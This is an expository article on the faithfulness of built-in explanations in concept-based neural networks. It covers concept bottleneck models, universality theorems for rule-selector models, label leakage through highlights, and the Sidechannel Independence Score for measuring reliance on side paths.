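# Expressivity theorems and the faithfulness of built-in explanations

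## What is a built-in explanation, and when is it faithful?

Most neural networks turn an input into a prediction through layers of numbers that have no agreed meaning, so researchers who want to know why a network gave a particular answer usually have to analyze it after training. The alternative is a built-in explanation, which the network's architecture is designed to produce on the way to the prediction. It can be highlighted parts of the input, a logical rule, or a set of scores for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "black wings" on a bird. A concept-based model is a network that predicts named concepts and uses them to predict the label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

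One of their illustrations is a photograph of a living room. The model gives it a score of 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for being indoors and, wrongly, 0.8 for containing a bed. Suppose that the model then multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the higher total:

| Concept | Score | Weight for "living room" | Weight for "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
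| Bright | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| Indoor | 0.8 | +2 | +1 |
| Bed | 0.8 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The answer is "bedroom", and the explanation is the arithmetic itself. Of the 2.4 points for "bedroom", 1.6 come from the bed score. A user who knows that the room has no bed can find the mistake and correct it by setting that score to 0. The totals become 2.2 for "living room" and 0.8 for "bedroom", and the prediction changes to the right class. This is called a concept intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept with its true value at test time and observing the new label prediction.

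An intervention changes a number inside the model without changing anything in the world. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with arthritis. Swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it, so correcting the model's swelling score can improve its diagnosis, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis. In the paper's experiments, such corrections usually lowered the error, though not in every model.

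### Concept bottleneck models and how they learn

The room classifier is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a design that Koh and colleagues named. Its concept encoder, g, maps an input x to k concept scores, and its label predictor, f, maps those scores to a label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the label only through the scores. In the example, k is 3 and f is a weighted sum, or linear predictor, which Knab and colleagues found to be by far the most common choice. Building a CBM takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to k neurons, and add a training penalty for each neuron that departs from its annotated concept.

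A soft score is a real number, such as 0.8. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, read a score of 0.8 for "red" as an 80% probability that the object is red. Rounding that score to 0 or 1 gives a hard score. Soft scores do not have to be probabilities. In some of Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers, f received the raw values that come before the conversion to probabilities, which can be any real number. A soft score can carry more information than the yes-or-no answer in a hard score. For example, 0.81 and 0.83 both round to "present", but a label predictor can respond to the difference between them.

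Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts on examples annotated with both concepts and labels. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the label predictor f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. At test time, f receives the encoder's scores instead. Sequential training trains the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f to predict the label from the encoder's imperfect scores. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the designer sets λ. A small λ favors accurate labels over accurate concepts, and as λ approaches zero the result is an ordinary network. Joint training is the only one of the three methods in which label errors change the encoder, so improving label accuracy can pull a score away from the concept it is named after.

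The standard image benchmark for these models is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Caltech lists 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each photograph annotated with 312 binary attributes such as wing color. Researchers usually reduce these to 112 concepts, following Koh and colleagues, who gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote over its annotations, then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species.

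On CUB, Koh and colleagues' models misclassified 24.0% of test photographs after independent training, 24.3% after sequential training and 19.9% after joint training. An ordinary network trained only on species labels misclassified 17.5%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which joint training predicts labels best and independent training predicts concepts best. The claim about concepts doesn't hold on CUB, where the joint model's average concept error was 3.1%, slightly lower than the independent model's 3.4%.

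### Three conditions for faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones the prediction depended on, and if its terms have their ordinary meaning. Explanations made after training often fall short of this. For example, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, and find that those values contain information about beds. But a successful probe establishes only that the information is present, and the network may not use it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

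The step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer resembles a built-in explanation, but it has a different weakness. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) notes that the answer depends on the original question as well as on the written steps. The steps may therefore leave out what determined the answer.

A CBM avoids both problems by construction, because f has nothing to work with except the scores. That is not enough for faithfulness. Moreau and colleagues require in addition that the model detect its concepts accurately and that each concept's representation encode only its intended meaning. For concept-based models in general, faithfulness comes down to three conditions:

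1. Each score stands for the concept in its name.
2. The label depends on the input only through the scores.
3. A person can read the map from scores to label.

A model can violate any one of these while meeting the other two. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes the last two as representation interpretability and functional interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it derives only from units of information that people can interpret, which are the concepts in a concept-based model. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the function that produces the label.

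Their example is a model with accurate concept scores and one extra neuron that receives information directly from the input. The neuron creates a side path, which is a route from the input to the label that bypasses the concept scores. If the neuron holds the label itself and the map f is linear, anyone can see from the weights that the model copies the neuron, but the concepts play no part in the prediction. If the neuron instead holds a constant and f is a large neural network, the label depends only on the concepts, but nobody can tell from f how they combine to produce it.

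Debot and Marra assume that the concepts keep their meaning, but Knab and colleagues describe an encoder for which this fails. It associates grass with the concept "outdoors" because most outdoor photographs contain grass. If the model had a linear label predictor and no side path, every prediction would pass through its concept scores and every weight could be inspected. Yet for a photograph of an indoor football field, the explanation would include "outdoors" when the evidence was grass. The model could still have high concept accuracy, because if nearly all the test photographs with grass were also taken outdoors, the score would be equally accurate whether it detected grass or outdoor settings.

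A score can track the right concept and still have leakage, which is information in the concept's representation about the label or other concepts that the true concept does not contain. For example, a bed score that is always 0.81 for beds in hotels and 0.83 for beds in homes would detect beds correctly, but the label predictor could also use it to distinguish hotels from homes.

Even without such defects, a score's meaning can be less clear than its name suggests. A value near zero may reflect weak evidence for the concept, evidence against it, or no evidence either way. Knab and colleagues note that many CBMs do not distinguish these cases. CUB adds to the ambiguity by giving all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a photograph can be labeled "black wings" even when the bird's wings are out of view.

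Each of the conditions is a matter of degree. A model may use its side path for a few predictions or for nearly all of them. Readability depends on the reader, as Debot and Marra acknowledge, and on size. A linear predictor for CUB with 112 concepts and 200 species has 22,400 weights, even though each one is simple. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built by Madsen and colleagues, shows how a large system can meet some conditions more fully than others. Its designers annotated text with a library of over 33,000 concepts and made the score for each possible output word an exact sum of contributions. The addition is transparent, but the sum includes parts that no named concept accounts for, so the named concepts give only some of the reasons for an output.

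### Incomplete concept sets

The listed concepts may not determine the label, which is a problem for the simplest solution, a strict bottleneck with no side paths. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognize reptiles without "scales" among its concepts. Such a concept set is incomplete, meaning that the input contains information relevant to the label that the concepts lack.

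The exact definition uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit of uncertainty is the bit. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, one with odds of nine to one has about 0.47 bits, and one with a known answer has none. Writing H(Y) for the uncertainty about a label Y, and H(Y|C) for the average uncertainty that remains once the concepts C are known, the mutual information between them is

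I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C).

It is zero if the concepts reveal nothing about the label. The conditional version, I(Y;X|C), measures how much the input X still reveals about the label to someone who already knows the concepts:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is greater than 0.

If a collection of photographs shows lizards, snakes, dogs and birds equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given photograph shows a reptile. The concepts "four legs" and "wings" remove that uncertainty for half the photographs, because an animal with neither must be a snake and one with wings must be a bird. The other half show lizards and dogs, which both have four legs and no wings, so the full bit remains. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, and since the photograph itself would remove all of it, I(Y;X|C) is 0.5 bits. A label predictor that receives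 only the true values of these two concepts can do no better than chance on the lizards and dogs, which limits its accuracy to 75%. Adding "scales" to the concepts reduces I(Y;X|C) to zero and removes the limit.

The loss can be just as large on real images. Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB down to 22 concepts and trained an independent CBM, which classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side path of 500 unlabeled neurons reached 73.3%. But when the concepts suit the task, a bottleneck may not reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts like those radiologists use to assign the grade. Their sequential and joint CBMs had slightly lower error than the ordinary network. However, arthritis grading is unusual in having an agreed list of relevant features. Debot and Marra think it is often infeasible to design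 a concept set that captures everything a task requires.

A strict bottleneck can also fail even when the list of concepts is complete. Debot and Marra consider two concepts and a label that applies when exactly one of them is present. The concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four cases. A side path lets the network compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" outside the concept scores, so a linear predictor only has to add the two. A simple, readable label predictor f may therefore need its side path more than a complicated one does, which can leave more of the prediction outside the concepts.

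Because of these losses, designers want a guarantee that their architecture does not limit accuracy. Such guarantees follow the pattern of the universal approximation theorem for ordinary neural networks. Under that theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some sufficiently large network stays within that margin of the function across the whole range. The theorem covers what a network can represent, not whether training will find the right weights or whether a network of practical size will be large enough. The corresponding property for concept-based models is being a universal classifier, which means that the model family can match any input-to-label function as closely as an unrestricted neural network can. A CBM whose scores contain nothing beyond the true concepts lacks this property when its concept set is incomplete,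 as the lizard and dog examples show.

Several newer designs do have this property. Debot and colleagues proved it for a model that selects a logical rule for each input and applies the rule to the concepts, and *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) contains a similar proof for a second rule-based model. Debot and colleagues write that their result holds "irrespective of which concepts are employed". In principle, then, a room classifier of this kind could have "feathers" and "beak" as its only concepts, label every room correctly, and explain each label in terms of feathers and beaks. If a model can fit any function with any concepts, it is unclear what its concepts explain.

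## How can a model fit any function whatever its concepts are?

In models with this property, the input affects the label in two ways. The model computes concept scores from the input, as any concept-based model does, and the input also determines how the model turns those scores into a label. If that second influence is flexible enough, the model can reach any label from any scores. The clearest case is the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, the rule-selecting model for which Debot and colleagues proved their theorem.

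### A selector and a rulebook

The memory reasoner has a concept encoder, a rulebook and a selector. The rulebook is a short list of logical rules for each label, which the model learns during training. The selector is a neural network that takes the input and picks one rule. The model then evaluates that rule on the concept scores, and the label applies if the rule is true.

In each rule, every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. A positive concept must be present, a negative concept must be absent, and an irrelevant concept has no effect. With the concepts "red", "square" and "table", for example, the rule "apple if red and not table" makes "red" positive, "table" negative and "square" irrelevant. If all the concepts are irrelevant, the rule has no conditions and is always true.

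More exactly, the selector gives each rule s a probability p(s|x), and the model averages over the rules:

p(y=1|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) · vₛ(x).

Here vₛ(x), the value of rule s, is a product with one factor per concept: the concept's score if its role is positive, one minus the score if its role is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues first rounded the scores to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage, so each rule was either true or false.

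This design is attractive because people can read the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model. In the experiments, the rulebook never had more than 20 rules per label. However, the selector is an ordinary network that nobody can read, and it chooses a rule based on the input. This makes it a side path, because the input can change the label by changing the rule, even when the concept scores stay the same.

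### The three-rule proof

Debot and colleagues' theorem states that the memory reasoner is a universal classifier for yes-or-no labels if its rulebook has more than three rules. The proof uses only three, so three are enough:

- The empty rule has no conditions and is always true.
- The all-present rule requires every concept to be present.
- The all-absent rule requires every concept to be absent.

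Take any yes-or-no function that the model should match, and any input. The selector can always produce the right answer:

1. If the answer should be yes, it picks the empty rule, which is true whatever the scores are.
2. If the answer should be no and at least one concept score is below 0.5, it picks the all-present rule. At least one condition fails, so the rule is false.
3. If the answer should be no and every score is 0.5 or higher, it picks the all-absent rule. Every condition fails, so the rule is false.

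These cases cover every input. The remaining step is to show that a neural network can choose the right rule for each one. The right rule depends only on the input, since the input determines both the desired answer and the concept scores. Choosing a rule is therefore a three-way classification of inputs, which a large enough network can approximate as closely as it can any other classification. The argument doesn't use the meaning of the concepts, so the theorem holds whatever they are.

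If the room classifier with only "feathers" and "beak" as concepts has to recognize living rooms, its selector could handle four photographs as follows:

| Photograph | Feathers | Beak | Selected rule | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 0.1 | 0.3 | Empty | True | Living room |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.3 | Feathers and beak | False | Not a living room |
| Living room with a parrot | 0.9 | 0.8 | Empty | True | Living room |
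| Kitchen with a parrot | 0.9 | 0.8 | No feathers and no beak | False | Not a living room |

All four answers are right. They stay the same without rounding, because the "feathers and beak" rule has a value of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the kitchen, and the "no feathers and no beak" rule has a value of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the kitchen with a parrot. The two photographs without a parrot have identical concept scores, and so do the two with a parrot, so a label predictor that received only the scores could not distinguish the rooms in either pair.

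The explanation for the plain kitchen is that a living room must have feathers and a beak, and this room has neither. The concept scores are accurate, and the answer follows logically from the rule. But the selector would have picked a different rule for a photograph of a living room, and the explanation leaves out why it picked this one. Debot and colleagues concede that if the model learns these three rules, "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y", where y is the label.

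### Two rules that look harmless

A reader of the rulebook might notice an empty rule, or a rule that demands every concept at once. A later proof needs neither. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* extends the memory reasoner so that rules also predict some of the concepts from others. Its selector receives those other concepts along with an embedding, which is a list of unlabeled numbers computed from the input. The paper's theorem requires at least two rules for each concept and label, and the proof builds them from any one concept:

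- Living room if feathers.
- Living room if no feathers.

When the desired answer and the concept are both yes or both no, the selector picks "living room if feathers". When they differ, it picks "living room if no feathers". For a living room without a bird, the desired answer is yes and the concept is no, so the model uses "living room if no feathers" and answers yes. For a kitchen without a bird, both are no, so it uses "living room if feathers" and answers no.

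The selector therefore has to compute only whether the label agrees with one concept. That is no easier than classifying the photograph, because the feathers score and this agreement together determine the label. Yet each rule is short, mentions a real concept and can be either true or false, so someone who checks one prediction at a time sees nothing odd about the form of the explanation. Only comparing the two rules shows that either label is possible whatever the concept's value. The original memory reasoner can express the same two rules, so they would have been enough for its theorem as well.

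Some of the rules that the hierarchical model learned in practice depend on the selector in this way. One rule from the bird images is "black throat if not yellow throat". The paper takes this to show that the model learned that the two colors exclude each other. But the rule is wrong for a bird with a white throat, so it works only if the selector picks it just for birds with black or yellow throats. The paper accepts such rules when the concepts are insufficient, because "only the selected rule is required to yield the correct prediction".

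### Prototypes and verification

Both rule-based models have two safeguards. One is a training term that favors prototypical rules, which describe the examples the model applies them to. When the correct label is yes, the term multiplies the selected rule's contribution by one factor per concept. The factor is 1 if the concept's role in the rule matches its true value, 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant to the rule, and 0 if the role contradicts the value.

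For a living room without a bird, the empty rule gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "no feathers and no beak" gets 1. With 12 concepts, the empty rule would get 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. Training therefore strongly favors replacing the empty rule with a more specific one. When examples with different values of a concept share a rule, the rule scores best by treating that concept as irrelevant, so the term also discourages conditions that do not fit all of a rule's examples.

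However, the term does not apply when the correct label is no, because a rule that matches all the concepts of an example is true for that example and so cannot produce the answer no. Debot and colleagues therefore allow the rules selected for negative examples to be unrepresentative, and they list the restriction to positive explanations among the model's limitations.

Because of the exemption, the selector can still determine every answer by itself. It can pick "no feathers and no beak" for every living room without a bird, which earns the full factor of 1, and "feathers and beak" for every kitchen without a bird, where the term does not apply. The construction in the two-rule proof also passes, since whenever the answer is yes, the selected rule matches the value of the concept it mentions. The safeguard makes rules describe the positive examples, but those rules can still be irrelevant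 to the label.

Formal verification is the other safeguard, and it is stronger. Debot and colleagues translate the rulebook into a logical formula in which the selector's choice is left open, and then test whether a given property follows from it. Suppose that a label has two rules, "c₁" and "c₁ and not c₂". The formula is

y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂),

where exactly one of s₁ and s₂ is true, depending on which rule the selector picks. Both ways of making y true require c₁. The model therefore cannot assign the label when c₁ is absent from its concept scores, on any input and with any selector. Testing the model on examples could not establish this.

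The same method verifies nothing when applied to the rules in either proof. For every combination of concept values, one available choice makes the label true and another makes it false, so no property connecting the concepts to the label follows from the formula. To fit any function with any concepts, a rulebook must keep both answers available for every combination of concepts that occurs. A verified property such as "never apple when blue" removes one of the answers for some combinations, so a rulebook with such a property cannot have the flexibility that the theorem describes.

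Debot and colleagues verified such a property in a model trained on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With 12 concepts, their model had three rules for "wavy hair". Two require that the person is not bald. The third requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair", so the researchers treat it as always false. The model therefore never labels a bald person as having wavy hair, provided that its encoder never scores anyone as both bald and blond. But the rules do not limit when the model can answer no to "wavy hair", because the selector can withhold the label from anyone by choosing the third rule.

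### Weights that change with the input

The same thing can happen in models without logical rules. *Self-explaining neural networks* are a design that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, developed from the linear predictor. The output is still a weighted sum of concept scores, but a neural network now computes the weights afresh for each input:

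f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here the hᵢ(x) are the concept scores and the θᵢ(x) are the weights. The explanation consists of the two lists.

This design can match any function F if every concept score is 1 for all inputs, θ₁(x) = F(x) and the other weights are zero, because the sum is then F(x). Concept scores that vary also work. If the score for feathers is never exactly zero, its weight can be F(x) divided by that score. Suppose a photograph of a living room and one of a kitchen both have a feathers score of 0.1, and the outputs should be +2 and −2 respectively. Weights of +20 and −20 produce those outputs, so in the explanations feathers count strongly for "living room" in the first photograph and strongly against it in the second.

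Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognized the problem, writing that without further constraints, a model with input-dependent weights is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. They also deliberately put most of the model's capacity in the weights so that it would perform well even with very simple concepts.

Their main safeguard is a stability condition, under which the weights may change only as the concepts change. For every input x₀ there must be a surrounding region and a number L such that, for all x in the region,

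‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

If the concept scores are constant, the right-hand side is zero, so neither the weights nor the output can change within the region. The model would then give the same output over any connected range of inputs. The condition therefore rules out the construction with constant concepts. It is less effective against an irrelevant concept whose score shifts slightly with every change to the image, because L can be as large as necessary and can differ from one input to the next.

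Because this condition is hard to impose directly, training uses a penalty instead:

‖∇f(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖.

The gradient ∇ describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the input. By the product rule, ∇f is the sum of Σᵢ θᵢ∇hᵢ, which comes from changes in the concepts, and Σᵢ hᵢ∇θᵢ, which comes from changes in the weights. The penalty subtracts the concept term, so it measures the size of the weight term. A model with a low penalty behaves like a fixed linear predictor when the input changes slightly.

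The penalty has no such effect on inputs that are far apart. A model could have constant concepts and no penalty if its output were flat around every training image and changed only in the gaps between them. When the model learns its own concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this by also penalizing the model if a second network cannot reconstruct the input from the concept scores, which would be impossible if the scores were constant. This second penalty preserves information about the input but does not give the concepts a meaning, which people have to work out afterwards from the training examples with the highest scores.

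### Highlights that encode the label

Some models offer a highlighted part of the input as their explanation. A selector picks a small part, such as a few pixels or words, and a predictor produces the label from that part alone. The selector has access to the whole input, so its choice of highlight can also give the predictor information about the parts left out.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing method of this kind, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and allowed it to select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the selector recognizes the digit and encodes it in the position of the pixel it picks. The predictor then translates that position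 back into a digit.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to classify images in which each pixel had an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Because the remaining pixels are chosen at random, their positions carry no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to learn from their brightness. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the rate of guessing among ten digits. An older test trains the evaluator on the highlights themselves, so the evaluator can learn the code and give meaningless highlights a high score.

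The paper also proves that the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the objective penalizes each additional selected feature. This is a stronger kind of result than the theorems about rules, which show that a model can have an empty explanation, because it shows that joint training of the selector and predictor favors such an explanation over all others.

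In a second result, Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favors leaving out features that determine which other features matter. In one of their examples, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level may make a chest x-ray more relevant. The selector can use the troponin level to decide which evidence to highlight, and then leave troponin out. The memory reasoner has the same gap, because its explanation contains the rule the model applied but not the evidence that led the selector to that rule.

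Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs, as the evaluator is trained, and trains the selector to work with that predictor. The predictor never learns a code, so the selector can't improve the predictions by sending one. On the digits, REAL-X classified 93.8% of images correctly, and the evaluator reached 86.7% from REAL-X's highlights. INVASE, another existing method, classified 93.1% correctly, but the evaluator reached only 50.3% from INVASE's highlights.

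In the same comparison on x-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X classified 75.0% correctly. The evaluator classified 54.0% correctly from L2X's highlights, little better than chance. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 x-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

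Random masking rules out highlights that inform the predictor only by their position, but it does not guarantee that a highlight is representative of the evidence. For example, a restaurant review might contain both "delicious" and "slow" and give its overall verdict in the last sentence. A selector that has processed the last sentence could highlight "delicious" if the verdict is good and "slow" if it is bad. A predictor trained on random masks would tend to give the right answer because the highlighted word does support the label, but the last sentence determined which word was highlighted.

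The problem also affects self-explaining graph networks, which classify a graph, such as a molecule, and present part of it as the explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) analyzes the explanations that such a network would extract if it had perfect accuracy. The paper calls them "trivial explanations" because they focus only on subgraphs that let the model reproduce its prediction. It concludes that they can be counterintuitive, and that for some classifiers even combining many of them may not be informative. Jethani and colleagues point out that when a network outputs the weights of a linear model for each input, it can encode the label in those weights, as in the construction with +20 and −20 above.

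### What training finds

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes self-interpretable networks as ones that "inherently reveal the prediction rationale through model structures". The constructions show that structure alone cannot ensure this. But like the universal approximation theorem, they concern what a model can represent, not what it learns in training.

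Debot and colleagues published many of the rulebooks their models learned, and the results vary with the concepts. In one task, the model decided whether a colored digit was even or odd, using concepts for the ten digits and two colors. In every run it learned the correct rules, such as "even if the digit is 4", and treated color as irrelevant. It also learned all the correct rules for adding two digits, but there the selector received the concept scores instead of the images, which closed the side path.

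In a further test, the addition task had no concepts for 0 and 1, and the selector had access to the images. The memory reasoner still got 94.7% of the sums right, while the best model with a strict bottleneck got 77.6%. One of the memory reasoner's rules for the sum 4 requires a 3 and none of the other listed digits, to cover 1 + 3. A rule of the same form for the sum 3 covers 0 + 3. The rules cannot distinguish 1 + 3 from 0 + 3, so the selector must do it.

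With a single concept, training produced the construction in the proof. Debot and colleagues reduced the concepts for the celebrity photographs to "five o'clock shadow" and trained the model to predict black hair, wavy hair and whether the person was male. For each label, the published rulebook consists of an empty rule, a rule that requires five o'clock shadow, and a rule that requires its absence. With one concept, these are the proof's empty, all-present and all-absent rules. Debot and colleagues write that the rules "cannot be considered meaningful", and that this is to be expected with one concept. The model's accuracy remained high as concepts were removed, while the accuracy of models with a strict bottleneck fell sharply.

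Empty rules also appeared with a richer set of concepts. For restaurant reviews, the model had 12 concepts, which recorded whether the food, service, ambience and noise were good, bad or not mentioned. Its rulebook has an empty rule for "positive" and another for "negative", so the selector can give either label to any review. It also has rules that can never be true because they require the food to be both good and bad.

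Even the ordinary-looking rules overlap. One of the rules for "negative" applies when the food is bad, the service is not good, the ambience is not bad and the review does not mention noise. A rule for "positive" has the same conditions except the one about ambience, so it applies whenever the negative rule does. In a related experiment, Debot and colleagues gave the memory reasoner only the rules of a trained decision tree. The reasoner was more accurate than the tree, which they attribute to the selector. How much a trained model relies on its selector overall has to be measured.

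Better training does not necessarily improve the explanations. Jethani and colleagues tested the highlighting methods on artificial data in which one feature determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Their second result implies that a perfectly trained joint method with a penalty on extra features would never select that feature. They attribute INVASE's partial success to incomplete optimization, so more thorough training would have made its explanations worse.

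The accuracy scores did not reveal the problem in these experiments. On two of the three artificial datasets, INVASE was about one percentage point more accurate than REAL-X, even though it left out the deciding feature more than half the time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similarly small difference on handwritten digits, where their model reached 99.1% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. Without the penalty, though, slight changes to an image could produce very different and sometimes contradictory explanations.

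The theorems show that, for any concepts and any labels, some setting of the model's parameters is as accurate as an unrestricted network but has empty explanations. Other settings may be equally accurate and have good explanations. High accuracy therefore cannot show whether a trained model's explanations are good or empty.

Accuracy is more informative in a strict bottleneck whose scores contain only the true concept values. In the reptile example, such a model could not exceed 75% accuracy with the concepts "four legs" and "wings", so a result near that limit would show that it was using the concepts well. A memory reasoner with the same two concepts could reach 100%, but at least 25 percentage points of that would have to come from the selector, and a rule about legs and wings could not be the whole reason for those predictions.

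## How much do trained models rely on information outside their concepts?

A direct way to measure a model's reliance on its side path is to cut the path off and count how many predictions change. This is simple when the side path is a few unlabeled neurons. It is less clear how to disconnect the memory reasoner's choice of rule, because the model cannot predict anything without a rule. To handle these different kinds of side path, Debot and Marra write the common designs as versions of one general model, so that a single test applies to all of them.

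### One formula for models with a side path

In the general model, a concept encoder computes the concepts c from the input x, another network computes side-path information z from the same input, and a label predictor combines the two:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z).

The sum runs over all values of c and z, but many networks compute only one c and one z for each input. All the probability then falls on a single term, and the formula reduces to p(y|c,z).

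The designs differ mainly in what z is. In a hybrid CBM, z is a layer of extra neurons, called free activations, that sit beside the concept scores and have no assigned meaning. The bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 unlabeled neurons was a hybrid CBM.

A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network. Its hybrid version uses a readable predictor to compute a score from the concepts, then adds a residual, a single number computed from the input without going through the concepts. This number is enough to let the model fit any function. For example, if the concepts give "living room" 1.2 points and the total should be −2, the residual can be −3.2.

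A concept embedding model computes two embeddings for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mixes them in proportion to the concept score. If the score for "bed" is 0.8, the label predictor receives

0.8 × (embedding for "bed") + 0.2 × (embedding for "no bed").

With embeddings of (2, 1) and (0, −1), the mixture is (1.6, 0.6). The score affects the result, but the network computes both embeddings from the image. Two photographs with a bed score of 1 can therefore have different embeddings for "bed", perhaps one typical of hotels and one typical of homes. The label predictor can use this difference.

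Like the memory reasoner, the Deep Concept Reasoner applies a logical rule to the concepts, but a network generates a new rule for each input instead of using a fixed set of rules. The network does this by giving every concept two numbers, one for whether the concept matters and one for whether it should be present or absent. Nobody can therefore read the rules in advance.

The table lists these designs and one more, which computes unlabeled concepts and the weights of all concepts separately for each input, much as self-explaining neural networks do. The last column shows which functions of the concepts a model can still compute when z is the same for every input.

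| Design | Side-path information z | Label predictor | Functions of the concepts with z fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM, opaque | Free activations | Neural network | Any |
| Hybrid CBM, linear | Free activations | Weighted sum | Linear only |
| Concept embedding model | Two embeddings per concept | Neural network | Any |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A new rule for each input | Applies the rule | Linear only |
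| Memory reasoner | Choice of a rule from the rulebook | Applies the rule | Depends on the number of rules |
| CBM with additional unsupervised concepts | Unlabeled concepts and all weights | Weighted sum | Linear only |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | One number | Readable predictor plus that number | Depends on the readable predictor |

### Cutting off the side path

To cut off the side path, Debot and Marra replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. They obtain it either by averaging p(z|x) over the training data or by learning it during training. The model can then make predictions in what they call bottleneck mode:

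p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) · [Σ p(z) · p(y|c,z)],

where the outer sum runs over c and the inner sum over z. The part in brackets no longer contains x, so it is a fixed function of the concepts, and the model has become an ordinary CBM. Two images with the same concept scores now receive the same label. A room classifier with hard scores for "feathers" and "beak" could distinguish only four groups of images, however large its networks were. The model's ability to fit any function irrespective of its concepts came entirely from z, and it disappears when z stops depending on the input.

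The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the percentage of inputs for which the model's predicted label stays the same when the side path is cut off.

The score detects the empty explanations in the two-rule proof. Suppose that living rooms and kitchens, with and without a parrot, are equally common. The selector picks "living room if feathers" for half the photographs and "living room if no feathers" for the other half, so each rule has a probability of 0.5 in p(z). Whatever the feathers score is, one rule is true and the other is false, so the probability of "living room" is always 0.5. The model therefore gives every photograph the same answer, which matches the original prediction half the time, and the SIS is 50%.

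As the example shows, a model whose concepts do nothing can still score well above zero. If a label applies to only 5% of images, a model that always answers "no" in bottleneck mode can score about 95%. The score is therefore best compared with the agreement that a constant answer would achieve. For a task with many rare labels, Debot and Marra use a stricter score that counts a prediction as unchanged only if the answers for all labels match.

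The model's accuracy in the two modes also limits the score. If accuracy is A with the side path and B without it, at least a share A − B of the predictions must have changed, so the SIS cannot exceed 1 − (A − B). For example, a reptile classifier that is always right with its side path, but can reach only 75% accuracy from "four legs" and "wings" alone, has an SIS of at most 75%. Equal accuracy in both modes does not guarantee a high SIS, because removing the side path may correct as many predictions as it makes wrong.

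Since researchers compute the score on a sample of inputs, it has a sampling error. Debot and Marra bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent test images states that

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

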